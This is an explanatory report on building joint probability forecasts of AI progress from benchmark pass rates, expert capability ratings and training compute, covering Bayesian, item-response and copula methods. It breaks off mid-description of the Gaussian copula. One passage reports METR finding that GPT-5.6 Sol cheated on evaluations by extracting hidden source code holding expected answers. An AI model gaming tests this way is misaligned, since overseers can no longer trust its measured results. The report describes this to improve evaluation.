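# Joint forecasts of AI progress from benchmark scores, expert ratings and compute

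## What is a joint forecast of AI progress, and why make one?

A joint forecast of AI progress is a single probability distribution over several indicators, such as benchmark scores, expert ratings and estimates of the compute used to train a model. Most published forecasts cover one indicator at a time, for example the best score on a certain benchmark at the end of next year. A joint forecast also covers how the indicators depend on each other, so readers can use it to estimate how likely two of them are to pass given levels by the same date, or how much a surprise in one should change expectations about the other.

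### The indicators

The most familiar indicator is the pass rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system completes correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks in eleven domains, from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12%. A pass rate measures performance on particular tasks under particular test conditions, and the conditions matter a good deal. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir) reports that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first without the three domains in which the filters operate.

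The harness, meaning the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions, can make an even bigger difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that rival developers cannot use, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the general point into an equation, here without its subscripts:

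Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the observed score, θ the model's underlying capability, p the prompting or agent set-up, r the computation allowed during the test, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε the remaining error. The function h differs between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. A forecast of a pass rate therefore has to fix p, r and j or include changes in them in its uncertainty.

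An ordinal rating is a judgement on an ordered scale whose steps may differ greatly in size. For example, an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, rated the AI of November 2024 at level 3 of 5 for language and level 2 for social interaction. Ratings can cover abilities for which nobody has a good automatic test, but they are coarse, so systems can improve for a long time without changing level.

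Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This is only an upper bound for most of the models, and a commenter on the post points out that the largest could have used more. Developers also keep getting more capability out of the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks this gain in efficiency by how much less compute it takes over time to reach a fixed level of estimated capability, and by how much capability rises over time with a fixed amount of compute. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, which can be considerable for a long task.

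Many forecasts now also rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Like a pass rate, it is calculated from successes and failures on tasks, but it is expressed in units of time. The nonprofit METR, which developed the measure, gives models tasks that people have also done and judges each task's difficulty by how long people needed. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND. This means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it works unattended for five hours.

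Newer models have been harder to measure with this method. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted cheating, such as the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models remained weaker where the work calls for judgement, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Both sets of numbers could be right about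 their own tasks, since METR's original suite favours work that a computer can check, unlike a company's daily research. In that case, benchmark horizons and the length of real research tasks that AI can handle would need separate forecasts.

### What separate forecasts leave open

Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the values of n indicators on some future date. The marginal distribution of X₁ is the probability distribution of that indicator taken alone, F₁(x) = P(X₁ ≤ x). The joint distribution covers all of them together:

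F(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and … and Xₙ ≤ xₙ)

Summing a joint distribution over all values of every indicator but one gives that indicator's marginal. The marginals alone do not determine the joint distribution, because many joint distributions have the same marginals. These differ in their dependence, which is how the value of one indicator changes the probabilities for another. If the indicators are independent, the joint distribution is the product of the marginals, F₁(x₁) × … × Fₙ(xₙ), and learning one value does not change the forecasts of the others.

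Separate forecasts of two events can leave the probability of both undetermined. Let A be the event that the best pass rate on GDPx exceeds 50% by the end of 2027, and let B be the event that some developer has by then trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that each has probability 0.5. The probability of both cannot exceed 0.5, since A happens whenever both do. It also equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), and P(A or B) is at most 1, so it is at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Every value from 0 to 0.5 is possible.

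| P(A and B) | P(exactly one) | P(neither) | P(B) on learning that A happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 (independence) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both single forecasts are 50% in every row, so a forecaster who publishes only those two estimates has not chosen between the rows, and refining either estimate will not help them choose.

The gap between plausible joint probabilities widens with more events. Five events with probability 0.5 each have a 3% chance of all happening if they are independent, but the chance can be as high as 50%. Even if each event has probability 0.9, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and is 59% if they are independent.

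Multiplying the individual probabilities, the obvious shortcut, gives too low a chance of joint success when the quantities tend to rise together. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) found this error in predictions of sports box scores, the tables of statistics from games. A model that assumed independence systematically under-predicted how often several statistics passed their thresholds together, while a model that included dependence matched the observed frequencies well. AI forecasters have far fewer cases from which to estimate dependence than sports modelers do, so the example indicates the direction of the error for AI but not much about its size.

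AI indicators don't always improve together. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models, which are models before the later stages of training, and proposed it as a shared yardstick for the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Forecasts that tied benchmark scores tightly to perplexity would have missed that progress.

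A set of forecasts also has to be coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability and respects known constraints between indicators. Some of these constraints follow from definitions. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt must be at least 62.5%, and any forecast for a later model must also put the average score at or above the all-five score. Likewise, if success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, a model's 80% time horizon cannot be longer than its 50% horizon. Separate forecasts can easily break these rules without anyone noticing, especially when different people make them.

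### What a joint forecast is for

One use of a joint forecast is to find the chance that AI will cross several thresholds by a given date. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans. Their examples include AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If each of these triggers has a probability of 0.5 of being met by some year, the chance that at least one is met is between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that both are met is between 0 and 0.5. An agency therefore cannot work out how likely it is to need its contingency plan from the two separate forecasts alone.

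A joint forecast also specifies how much news about one indicator should change the forecast of another. At present people mostly judge this by intuition. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Many readers responded by moving their dates for very advanced AI earlier, while thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had expected something like it. Without a joint forecast written down beforehand, it is hard to tell whether the readers who moved a lot had started from different expectations or saw a tighter link between the speed of research and those dates. A joint forecast also lets people calculate the revision. In the 0.4 row of the table, for example, learning that A happened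 raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning that A did not happen lowers it to 0.2.

This kind of revision can't by itself show the effect of a policy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how capability would develop under different investment scenarios, because officials need to know whether their own actions change the odds. A joint distribution over investment and capability gives the probability of a given capability level among futures in which investment turned out to be high. Those futures may differ in other ways too, since investors tend to spend more when progress already looks good. Estimating the effect of a government's decision to raise investment therefore requires adding a causal model to the joint forecast.

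Finally, a joint forecast can expose contradictions between forecasts. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. If machines are better at every task, it is hard to see how a lack of ability could delay full automation by another 69 years. Sarma and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, in which case a long delay is possible and the answers may be consistent. The other is that the wording of a question affects the answers, in which case at least one of the medians does not reflect a considered belief. A joint question about the delay between the two events would have made respondents state whether they expected such a long gap.

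### How forecasters work now

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, divided forecasting techniques into statistical ones, such as extending a trend, and judgmental ones, such as surveys and prediction markets. They argued that work on AI would have to integrate insights from both. Six years later the methods still run mostly side by side. Sarma and colleagues, whose text language models largely drafted and whose citations the human team checked, describe four of them:

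- Surveys collect the beliefs of people who know the field. The 2047 median had been 2060 only a year earlier, and none of the respondents has a track record on this particular question.
- Forecasting platforms and prediction markets combine many people's estimates and react quickly to news. On the platform Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.
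- Compute-based models project when developers will have enough computation to reach some reference point, such as an estimate of what the human brain does. The best known gave a median of around 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and analyses with updated inputs give about 2030. Modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the answer by decades.
- Trend extrapolation extends measured series, such as the training compute of frontier models, which has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. It rests on observed data but cannot foresee a break in the trend.

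The shift towards earlier dates across these four methods is some evidence, but it seems weaker than four separate confirmations would be, because the methods share information. Updated compute models use the same trends that extrapolators extend, and markets and survey respondents both react to model releases. The review therefore seems to overstate the strength of the signal when it treats the methods as independent. Working out how much weaker the evidence is again requires estimating how much the methods depend on each other.

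Two families of methods try to combine the indicators into one distribution. One uses a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution and describes all the dependence between them. Forecasters can keep their existing forecasts for each indicator, such as a survey for the ratings and a trend for compute, and add the dependence afterwards. However, a copula does not explain why the indicators move together, and someone has to specify how strong the dependence is.

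Latent-capability models assume that the indicators depend on an unobserved variable, the AI model's capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one such number per AI model from all available benchmark scores, because no single benchmark covers every model and old benchmarks stop being informative. The Epoch Capabilities Index is another estimate of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it. If capability turns out higher than expected, the forecasts for all the benchmarks rise together. How well this works depends on whether one number can account for all the benchmark scores, and the perplexity figures are a reason for some caution about adding other kinds of indicator.

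In either case, a forecaster would naturally estimate the dependence between indicators from systems measured on more than one of them, but such systems are rare. In the sample of 62 systems that Costa assembled up to August 2026, only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and none of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

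## How is the uncertainty of each kind of indicator described?

A joint forecast needs a marginal distribution for each indicator, and one type of distribution will not fit them all. A pass rate lies between 0% and 100% and comes from counting successes. Training compute can be any positive number, and outsiders usually have to estimate it. A rating takes one of a few ordered values and depends partly on who gave it.

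### Pass rates as counts

Suppose a system attempts n questions and has the same probability p of solving each one, whatever happens on the others. The number it solves, S, then has a binomial distribution:

P(S = s) = C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s questions out of n. An evaluator knows s and n and wants to infer p. In Bayesian statistics this takes a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluator believes about p before the test. The test result turns the prior into a posterior distribution. If the prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), the posterior is Beta(α + s, β + n − s), so α and β work like successes and failures counted before the test. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which all values of p are equally likely.

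If a system solves 42 of 43 problems, a uniform prior gives a Beta(43, 2) posterior for its success rate. The mean is 43/45, or 95.6%, and the central 95% interval runs from about 88% to 99%. On a test this small, the raw score of 97.7% is compatible with failing roughly one in eight problems of the same kind.

Predicting the score on N fresh problems means allowing for uncertainty about p as well as luck on the new problems. The beta-binomial distribution covers both:

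P(K = k) = C(N, k) × B(α + k, β + N − k) / B(α, β)

K is the number of new problems solved, and α and β now come from the posterior. B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities of a beta distribution sum to 1. After a result of 42 out of 43, the beta-binomial gives a nearly 10% chance of five or more failures on another 43 problems, compared with 0.3% if 42/43 is taken as the true rate.

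The choice of prior usually matters little after a few dozen attempts. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested this kind of updating on 79 pairs of an AI system and a benchmark. Their prior had the weight of two observations, the same as the uniform prior, and a mean m calculated from public results on other benchmarks. After s successes in n attempts, their prediction is (2m + s)/(2 + n). After 31 attempts, the prior has 6% of the weight, and changing m from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the prediction by less than five percentage points. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The score improved from 0.253 before any attempts to 0.174 after 31.

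On this set of pairs, starting from 50% gave a slightly better average score than starting from the prior based on millions of public responses, while a prior with the weight of 32 observations did clearly worse. A weak prior therefore seems safer than a strong one for a forecaster with a few dozen results. Near the top of the scale, the prior still has some effect on the estimated failure rate. In the 42-of-43 case, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the estimated pass rate only from 95.6% to 97.3%, but it reduces the estimated failure rate by two fifths, from 4.4% to 2.7%.

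Ergun and colleagues warn that their posterior does not account for differences in difficulty between questions or dependence between outcomes. They also did not check whether the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should.

### The same questions or new ones

Differences in difficulty between questions change what the interval measures. A system that always solves half of a benchmark's questions and never solves the other half scores 50% on every run, although the binomial formula predicts some scatter. Its score would vary only with a new set of questions, which might contain more or fewer that it can solve.

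*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions (summarized in NIST's *New Report*). Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to tell which would do better on similar questions.

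If a system gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy on the 43 problems above is exactly 42/43, with no uncertainty. The interval of 88% to 99% describes its generalized accuracy, and only if the 43 problems resemble a random sample of the wider population. This is a strong assumption because benchmark writers usually pick questions for a purpose, such as testing the limits of the models available at the time. Forecasters also need to know which accuracy their question is about. A forecast of next year's published score on the same 43 problems concerns benchmark accuracy, while a claim about mathematical ability concerns something closer to generalized accuracy.

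Most language models do not give the same answers every time, because they choose their words partly at random. Let V_between be the variance of the success probabilities across questions, and V_within the average variance of repeated attempts at the same question. With n questions and r runs of each, the squared standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: V_within / (n × r)
- generalized accuracy: (V_between + V_within / r) / n

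In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with an average score of 83%, a V_between of 0.100 and a V_within of 0.041, the standard error after one run is 2.0 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.8 for generalized accuracy. Five runs reduce the first to 0.9 but the second only to 3.3. Repeating a benchmark therefore gives a precise score for that benchmark, but a precise estimate for the wider population of questions requires a test with more questions.

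The balance between the two variances differs from task to task. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each individual question, and performance varied more from question to question. On judging whether arguments are valid, the reverse was true, so extra runs would be more useful there.

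Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's capability together. This approach gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, for instance about how the difficulties are distributed. With results from 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and AI models find different questions hard, or the labels are inaccurate even for people. The first possibility is relevant to time horizons, which also rely on a human measure of difficulty, although the time a person takes is less subjective than a label.

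### Floors, ceilings and the logit scale

A system that guesses at random still gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Faulty questions, such as those whose official answer is wrong, can keep even an excellent system below 100%.

Item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results, handles both limits with two extra parameters. In the notation of *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), with the subscripts left out:

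P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The floor c allows for guessing. The ceiling d originally allowed for accidental mistakes by very able people, and later researchers have used it to identify questions that nobody can solve.

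A forecaster can apply the same correction to a whole benchmark. Suppose every question has four options and 5% of the official answers are wrong, so that c is about 0.25 and d about 0.95. If q is the pass rate after removing the effects of guessing and faulty questions, the observed score is 0.25 + 0.70q. An observed score of 60% then means that q is 50%, and an observed score of 90% means that q is about 93%. A forecaster who extended the trend in observed scores to 100% would be predicting a score that even a system that answered every question correctly should not reach. A score well above 95% would suggest that the system had learned the wrong official answers, or that the estimate of faulty questions was too high.

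Forecasters often convert pass rates to the logit scale, logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper or lower limit. An increase from 50% to 60% is 0.41 on this scale, while one from 85% to 95% is 1.21. This fits the IRT formula, in which equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score as a system approaches the ceiling. The logit-normal model assumes that logit(q) has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The median pass rate is then σ(μ), and all pass rates stay between 0% and 100%.

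A beta distribution would also stay within these limits, and it suits cases where the uncertainty comes from having seen a limited number of questions. For a future date, most of the uncertainty is about how capable systems will be by then. The logit-normal is more convenient for this because a forecaster can add a trend to μ and increase s for later dates. To forecast a score on a particular benchmark, the forecaster draws q from the logit-normal, applies the floor and ceiling, and then draws the number of correct answers.

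### Training compute

Where a developer publishes enough about a model, outsiders can count the operations. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four to calculate the correction. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

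If the number of parameters or tokens is secret, estimators work from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 145 days, perform about 10²⁷ operations. The inputs may come from news about data centres, remarks by staff or comparisons with similar models, so each can be far from the true value.

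Because the inputs are multiplied together, their errors also multiply, which means they add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 for the number of chips, 1.5 for the length of the run and 1.3 for utilisation. In log₁₀ terms these are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.11. If the errors are independent, the squares of these standard deviations add, giving a total standard deviation of 0.27, or a factor of 1.9. A sum of several independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which is the usual reason for modelling compute C as log-normal, meaning that log₁₀ C is normally distributed. But independence is questionable across a whole dataset. If estimators assume too high a utilisation for every model, all their estimates will be too high, and collecting more of them won't correct the error.

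The log-normal distribution describes an estimate that is uncertain rather than missing. For example, a forecaster might expect a system's training compute to be around 10²⁷ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log₁₀.

- A hardware-based estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with its own standard deviation of 0.3, would shift the forecaster's median to 6.4 × 10²⁶ and reduce the standard deviation to 0.24.
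- A statement by the developer that training took at most 10²⁷ FLOP would rule out the upper half of the distribution and move the median to 5.4 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's upper bound for most of its 2026 models is information of this kind.
- With no estimate at all, the forecast stays where it was, unless another indicator or the developer's silence is informative about compute.

When a system's compute is missing from the dataset, it is better to leave the value unknown and let the statistical model average over its possible values. Filling in a guess and treating it as a measurement is common, but it makes the dataset look more informative than it is. If the guess came from the system's benchmark scores, it also exaggerates how closely compute and scores are related.

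### How the OECD's ratings come about

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and the control of robots. Each has a five-level scale, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability (level 5).

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. The group relied on tests and competitions where they existed. It used expert judgement for social interaction and creativity, which had no formal assessments, and for the upper levels of many scales, which had no good benchmarks. The ratings describe the state of the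 art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at the level given.

The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024 and released the indicators as a beta version on 3 June 2025. It planned the first update for early 2026. Forecasters should record the date of the evidence as well as the publication date, because someone who matches these ratings with benchmark scores from June 2025 would be comparing systems from different generations.

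Because the steps between levels may differ in size, an average level of 2.5 has no clear meaning. The ordered-probit model avoids averaging levels. It assumes a continuous latent variable Z behind the rating, with Z = η + ε, where η is the expected position on the latent scale and ε is an error with a standard normal distribution. Four cut points κ₁ < κ₂ < κ₃ < κ₄ divide the scale into five stretches, one for each level. The probability of a rating Y at level k or below is

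P(Y ≤ k) = Φ(κₖ − η)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The stretches can differ in width, so a level that systems take a long time to get through has a wide stretch. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so modellers fix them by convention.

The OECD's ratings are too few to estimate the cut points from data. They give one level for each of the nine abilities at a single date, and all of these levels are 2 or 3, so the ratings contain almost no information about how far AI has to improve to get from level 3 to level 4. A forecast therefore has to take the cut points from someone's stated probabilities for each level.

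### Separating raters from what they rate

Ratings also reflect the habits of the people who give them. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) focuses on two such habits. Severe raters give work of the same quality lower scores than other raters do. Central raters avoid the ends of the scale, which makes good and bad systems look more alike.

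An ordered-probit model can allow for severity by subtracting a term for each rater from the latent variable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, which compares neighbouring levels:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives level k, θ is the quality of the rated output, δ is the strictness of the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is that rater's threshold between levels k − 1 and k. Raising a rater's ρ by 1 reduces the odds of the higher of two neighbouring levels to 37% of their previous value, for every output. Central raters, who favour the middle levels, have thresholds that are further apart.

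In a dataset from OpenAI, 15 people rated summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including many language models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After a statistical model adjusted for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two had been scored by raters who tended to give low ratings and to stay near the middle of the scale.

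The new ranking is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about the models, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries because the data did not allow them to estimate a version with source as a factor. The quality estimates for different sources may therefore not be on the same scale. Many summaries also had scores from only one rater.

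The method depends on overlap between raters. If one group rates only older systems and another only newer ones, harshness in the second group looks like slow progress. The OECD's published ratings give a single level per ability, without the individual judgements behind it, so nobody can estimate the raters' severity from them. If a new panel raises a rating from 2 to 3, readers will not know how much of the change is due to the panel and how much to progress in AI. Having some of the same people rate both times, or asking the new panel to re-rate the AI of 2024, would help separate the two.

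Agreement among raters does not solve this problem. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters who differ in severity should rate the same item differently, and that raters can agree on a biased judgement. For this kind of model, each rater's consistency matters more than agreement between raters.

### Ratings, scenarios and probabilities

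The OECD has also used its scales to describe possible futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a study by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sets out four scenarios and gives a level for every ability in each of them:

| Ability | Late 2024 | 2030: stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
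| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they consulted expected performance in line with the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The four scenarios assume that the abilities keep progressing at the same rates relative to each other as they do now. Eight variants relax this assumption or add possibilities. In one, digital abilities reach level 4 while physical ones stay at level 2.

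The table's starting point was already somewhat old when the study came out. The table draws on information up to October 2025 and reports changes "from 2025", but the changes are relative to the ratings of late 2024. If AI had moved up a level on some scale in the meantime, part of the change forecast for 2030 had already happened. A similar issue affects the time horizons that the study attaches to its scenarios. In mid-2030, AI would complete software tasks of about four hours half the time if progress stalls, and tasks of 24 days if progress continues. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours in December 2025, already above the figure for a stall.

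The OECD's level 3 for language is a judgement about AI that existed in November 2024. The level 4 in the "slows" column describes a hypothetical future, and the study gives no probability for that future. A marginal forecast needs a probability, such as a 50% chance that the language rating will be 4 or higher at the end of 2030. Experts who agree completely about today's level can disagree widely about that probability. A split among raters does not measure it either. If 30% of a panel rate today's systems at level 4 and the others at level 3, this does not mean that there is a 30% chance of reaching level 4 by next year.

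The two kinds of judgement also need different checks. Researchers can score a probability against the outcome once the forecast date arrives. A rating of today's systems has no such outcome, so they can check it only against other raters' judgements and the test evidence. A forecast of a future rating has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty, because the published level will depend on the raters of that time as well as on the AI.

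### A forecast for three indicators

The following example uses made-up numbers for one future date. The pass rate is the best score by any system on a benchmark that has no guessing floor or faulty questions. The rating is the level of the best AI on one five-level scale, and the training compute is the amount used to train the system with the best pass rate.

| Indicator | Marginal distribution | Median | 80% interval |
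|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Logit-normal, standard deviation 0.8 on the logit scale | 60% | 35% to 81% |
| Rating | Level 2 or below: 0.15; level 3: 0.35; level 4 or above: 0.50 | On the boundary between levels 3 and 4 | From level 2 or below to level 4 or above |
| Training compute | Log-normal, standard deviation 0.4 in log₁₀ | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A central 80% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the mean. The median pass rate of 60% is 0.405 on the logit scale, where the standard deviation is 0.8, so the interval is 0.405 ± 1.28 × 0.8, or −0.62 to 1.43. The logistic function converts these limits to pass rates of 35% and 81%. The interval extends 25 percentage points below the median but only 21 above it, because the same distance on the logit scale covers fewer percentage points as the rate approaches 100%.

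A standard deviation of 0.8 on the logit scale corresponds to about 19 percentage points near a score of 60%. If the benchmark consisted of 43 newly drawn questions, binomial variation would have a standard deviation of only 7.5 points. Most of this forecast's width therefore reflects uncertainty about progress, and a larger benchmark would not narrow it much.

For compute, the limits are 27 ± 1.28 × 0.4 in log₁₀, which is 26.49 and 27.51. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.5, or about eight months of progress if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of its growth rate since 2010. The mean is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 50% higher than the median, because very large values raise the average. Forecasters who give a single number for compute should therefore state whether it is a mean or a median.

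The 80% interval for the rating covers every level, so it is not useful. Because the rating has so few possible values, it is better to give probabilities for the levels. The ordered-probit model converts these probabilities into cut points. With η set to 0, the cut point between levels 2 and 3 is −1.04, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 0.15. The cut point between levels 3 and 4 is 0, since the probability of level 3 or below is 0.50. The forecast groups levels 1 and 2 together and levels 4 and 5 together, so it needs no other cut points.

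The cut points also show how new evidence would change the probabilities. If a finding raised η by 0.5, the probability of level 2 or below would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, the probability of level 3 would fall from 0.35 to 0.25, and the probability of level 4 or above would rise from 0.50 to 0.69.

Each of the three forecasts now has an underlying standard normal variable: (logit(q) − 0.405)/0.8 for the pass rate, Z for the rating, and (log₁₀ C − 27)/0.4 for compute. A pass rate of 81% and a training run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP both correspond to a value of 1.28, the 90th percentile. The marginal distributions do not determine how often such high values would occur together.

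## How does a copula join different kinds of indicator?

A copula puts the indicators on a common scale by replacing each value with its percentile in that indicator's own forecast. It then describes how often high or low percentiles occur together.

### Sklar's theorem

Let X be a continuous indicator with distribution function F. Its percentile, U = F(X), is a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is right, every value of U is equally likely, whatever the shape of F. A copula C is the joint distribution function of several such percentiles:

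C(u₁, …, uₙ) = P(U₁ ≤ u₁ and … and Uₙ ≤ uₙ)

Sklar's theorem, which dates from 1959, connects this function to the original indicators. For any joint distribution F with marginals F₁, …, Fₙ, there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The reverse also holds: any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution, which is why forecasters can keep their existing marginals.

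Simple copulas reproduce the rows of the earlier table for two events with probability 0.5 each. If the indicators are independent, C(u, v) = uv, which gives 0.25 at the two medians, where u = v = 0.5. If both indicators always land on the same percentile, C(u, v) = min(u, v), which gives 0.5. If one indicator's percentile is always as far above the 50th as the other's is below it, C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0), which gives 0. Every copula lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v).

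For continuous indicators, each joint distribution has exactly one copula. *Assessing Copula Models for Mixed Continuous-Ordinal Variables* (Pan and Joe, 2023) explains that with an ordinal variable, such as a rating, the joint distribution determines the copula only at the percentiles where one level ends and the next begins. In the illustrative forecast these are 0.15, between levels 2 and 3, and 0.50, between levels 3 and 4. Two copulas that agree at these percentiles give the same joint forecast, even if they differ everywhere else. The difference matters if someone later splits "level 4 or above" into levels 4 and 5. The new cut point falls at a percentile where the old forecast did not determine the copula, so the answer depends on which copula the forecaster chose.

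### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula borrows its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution. One simulated future takes three steps:

1. Draw three standard normal variables, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, with the chosen correlations between them.
2. Turn each one into a percentile, U = Φ(Z).
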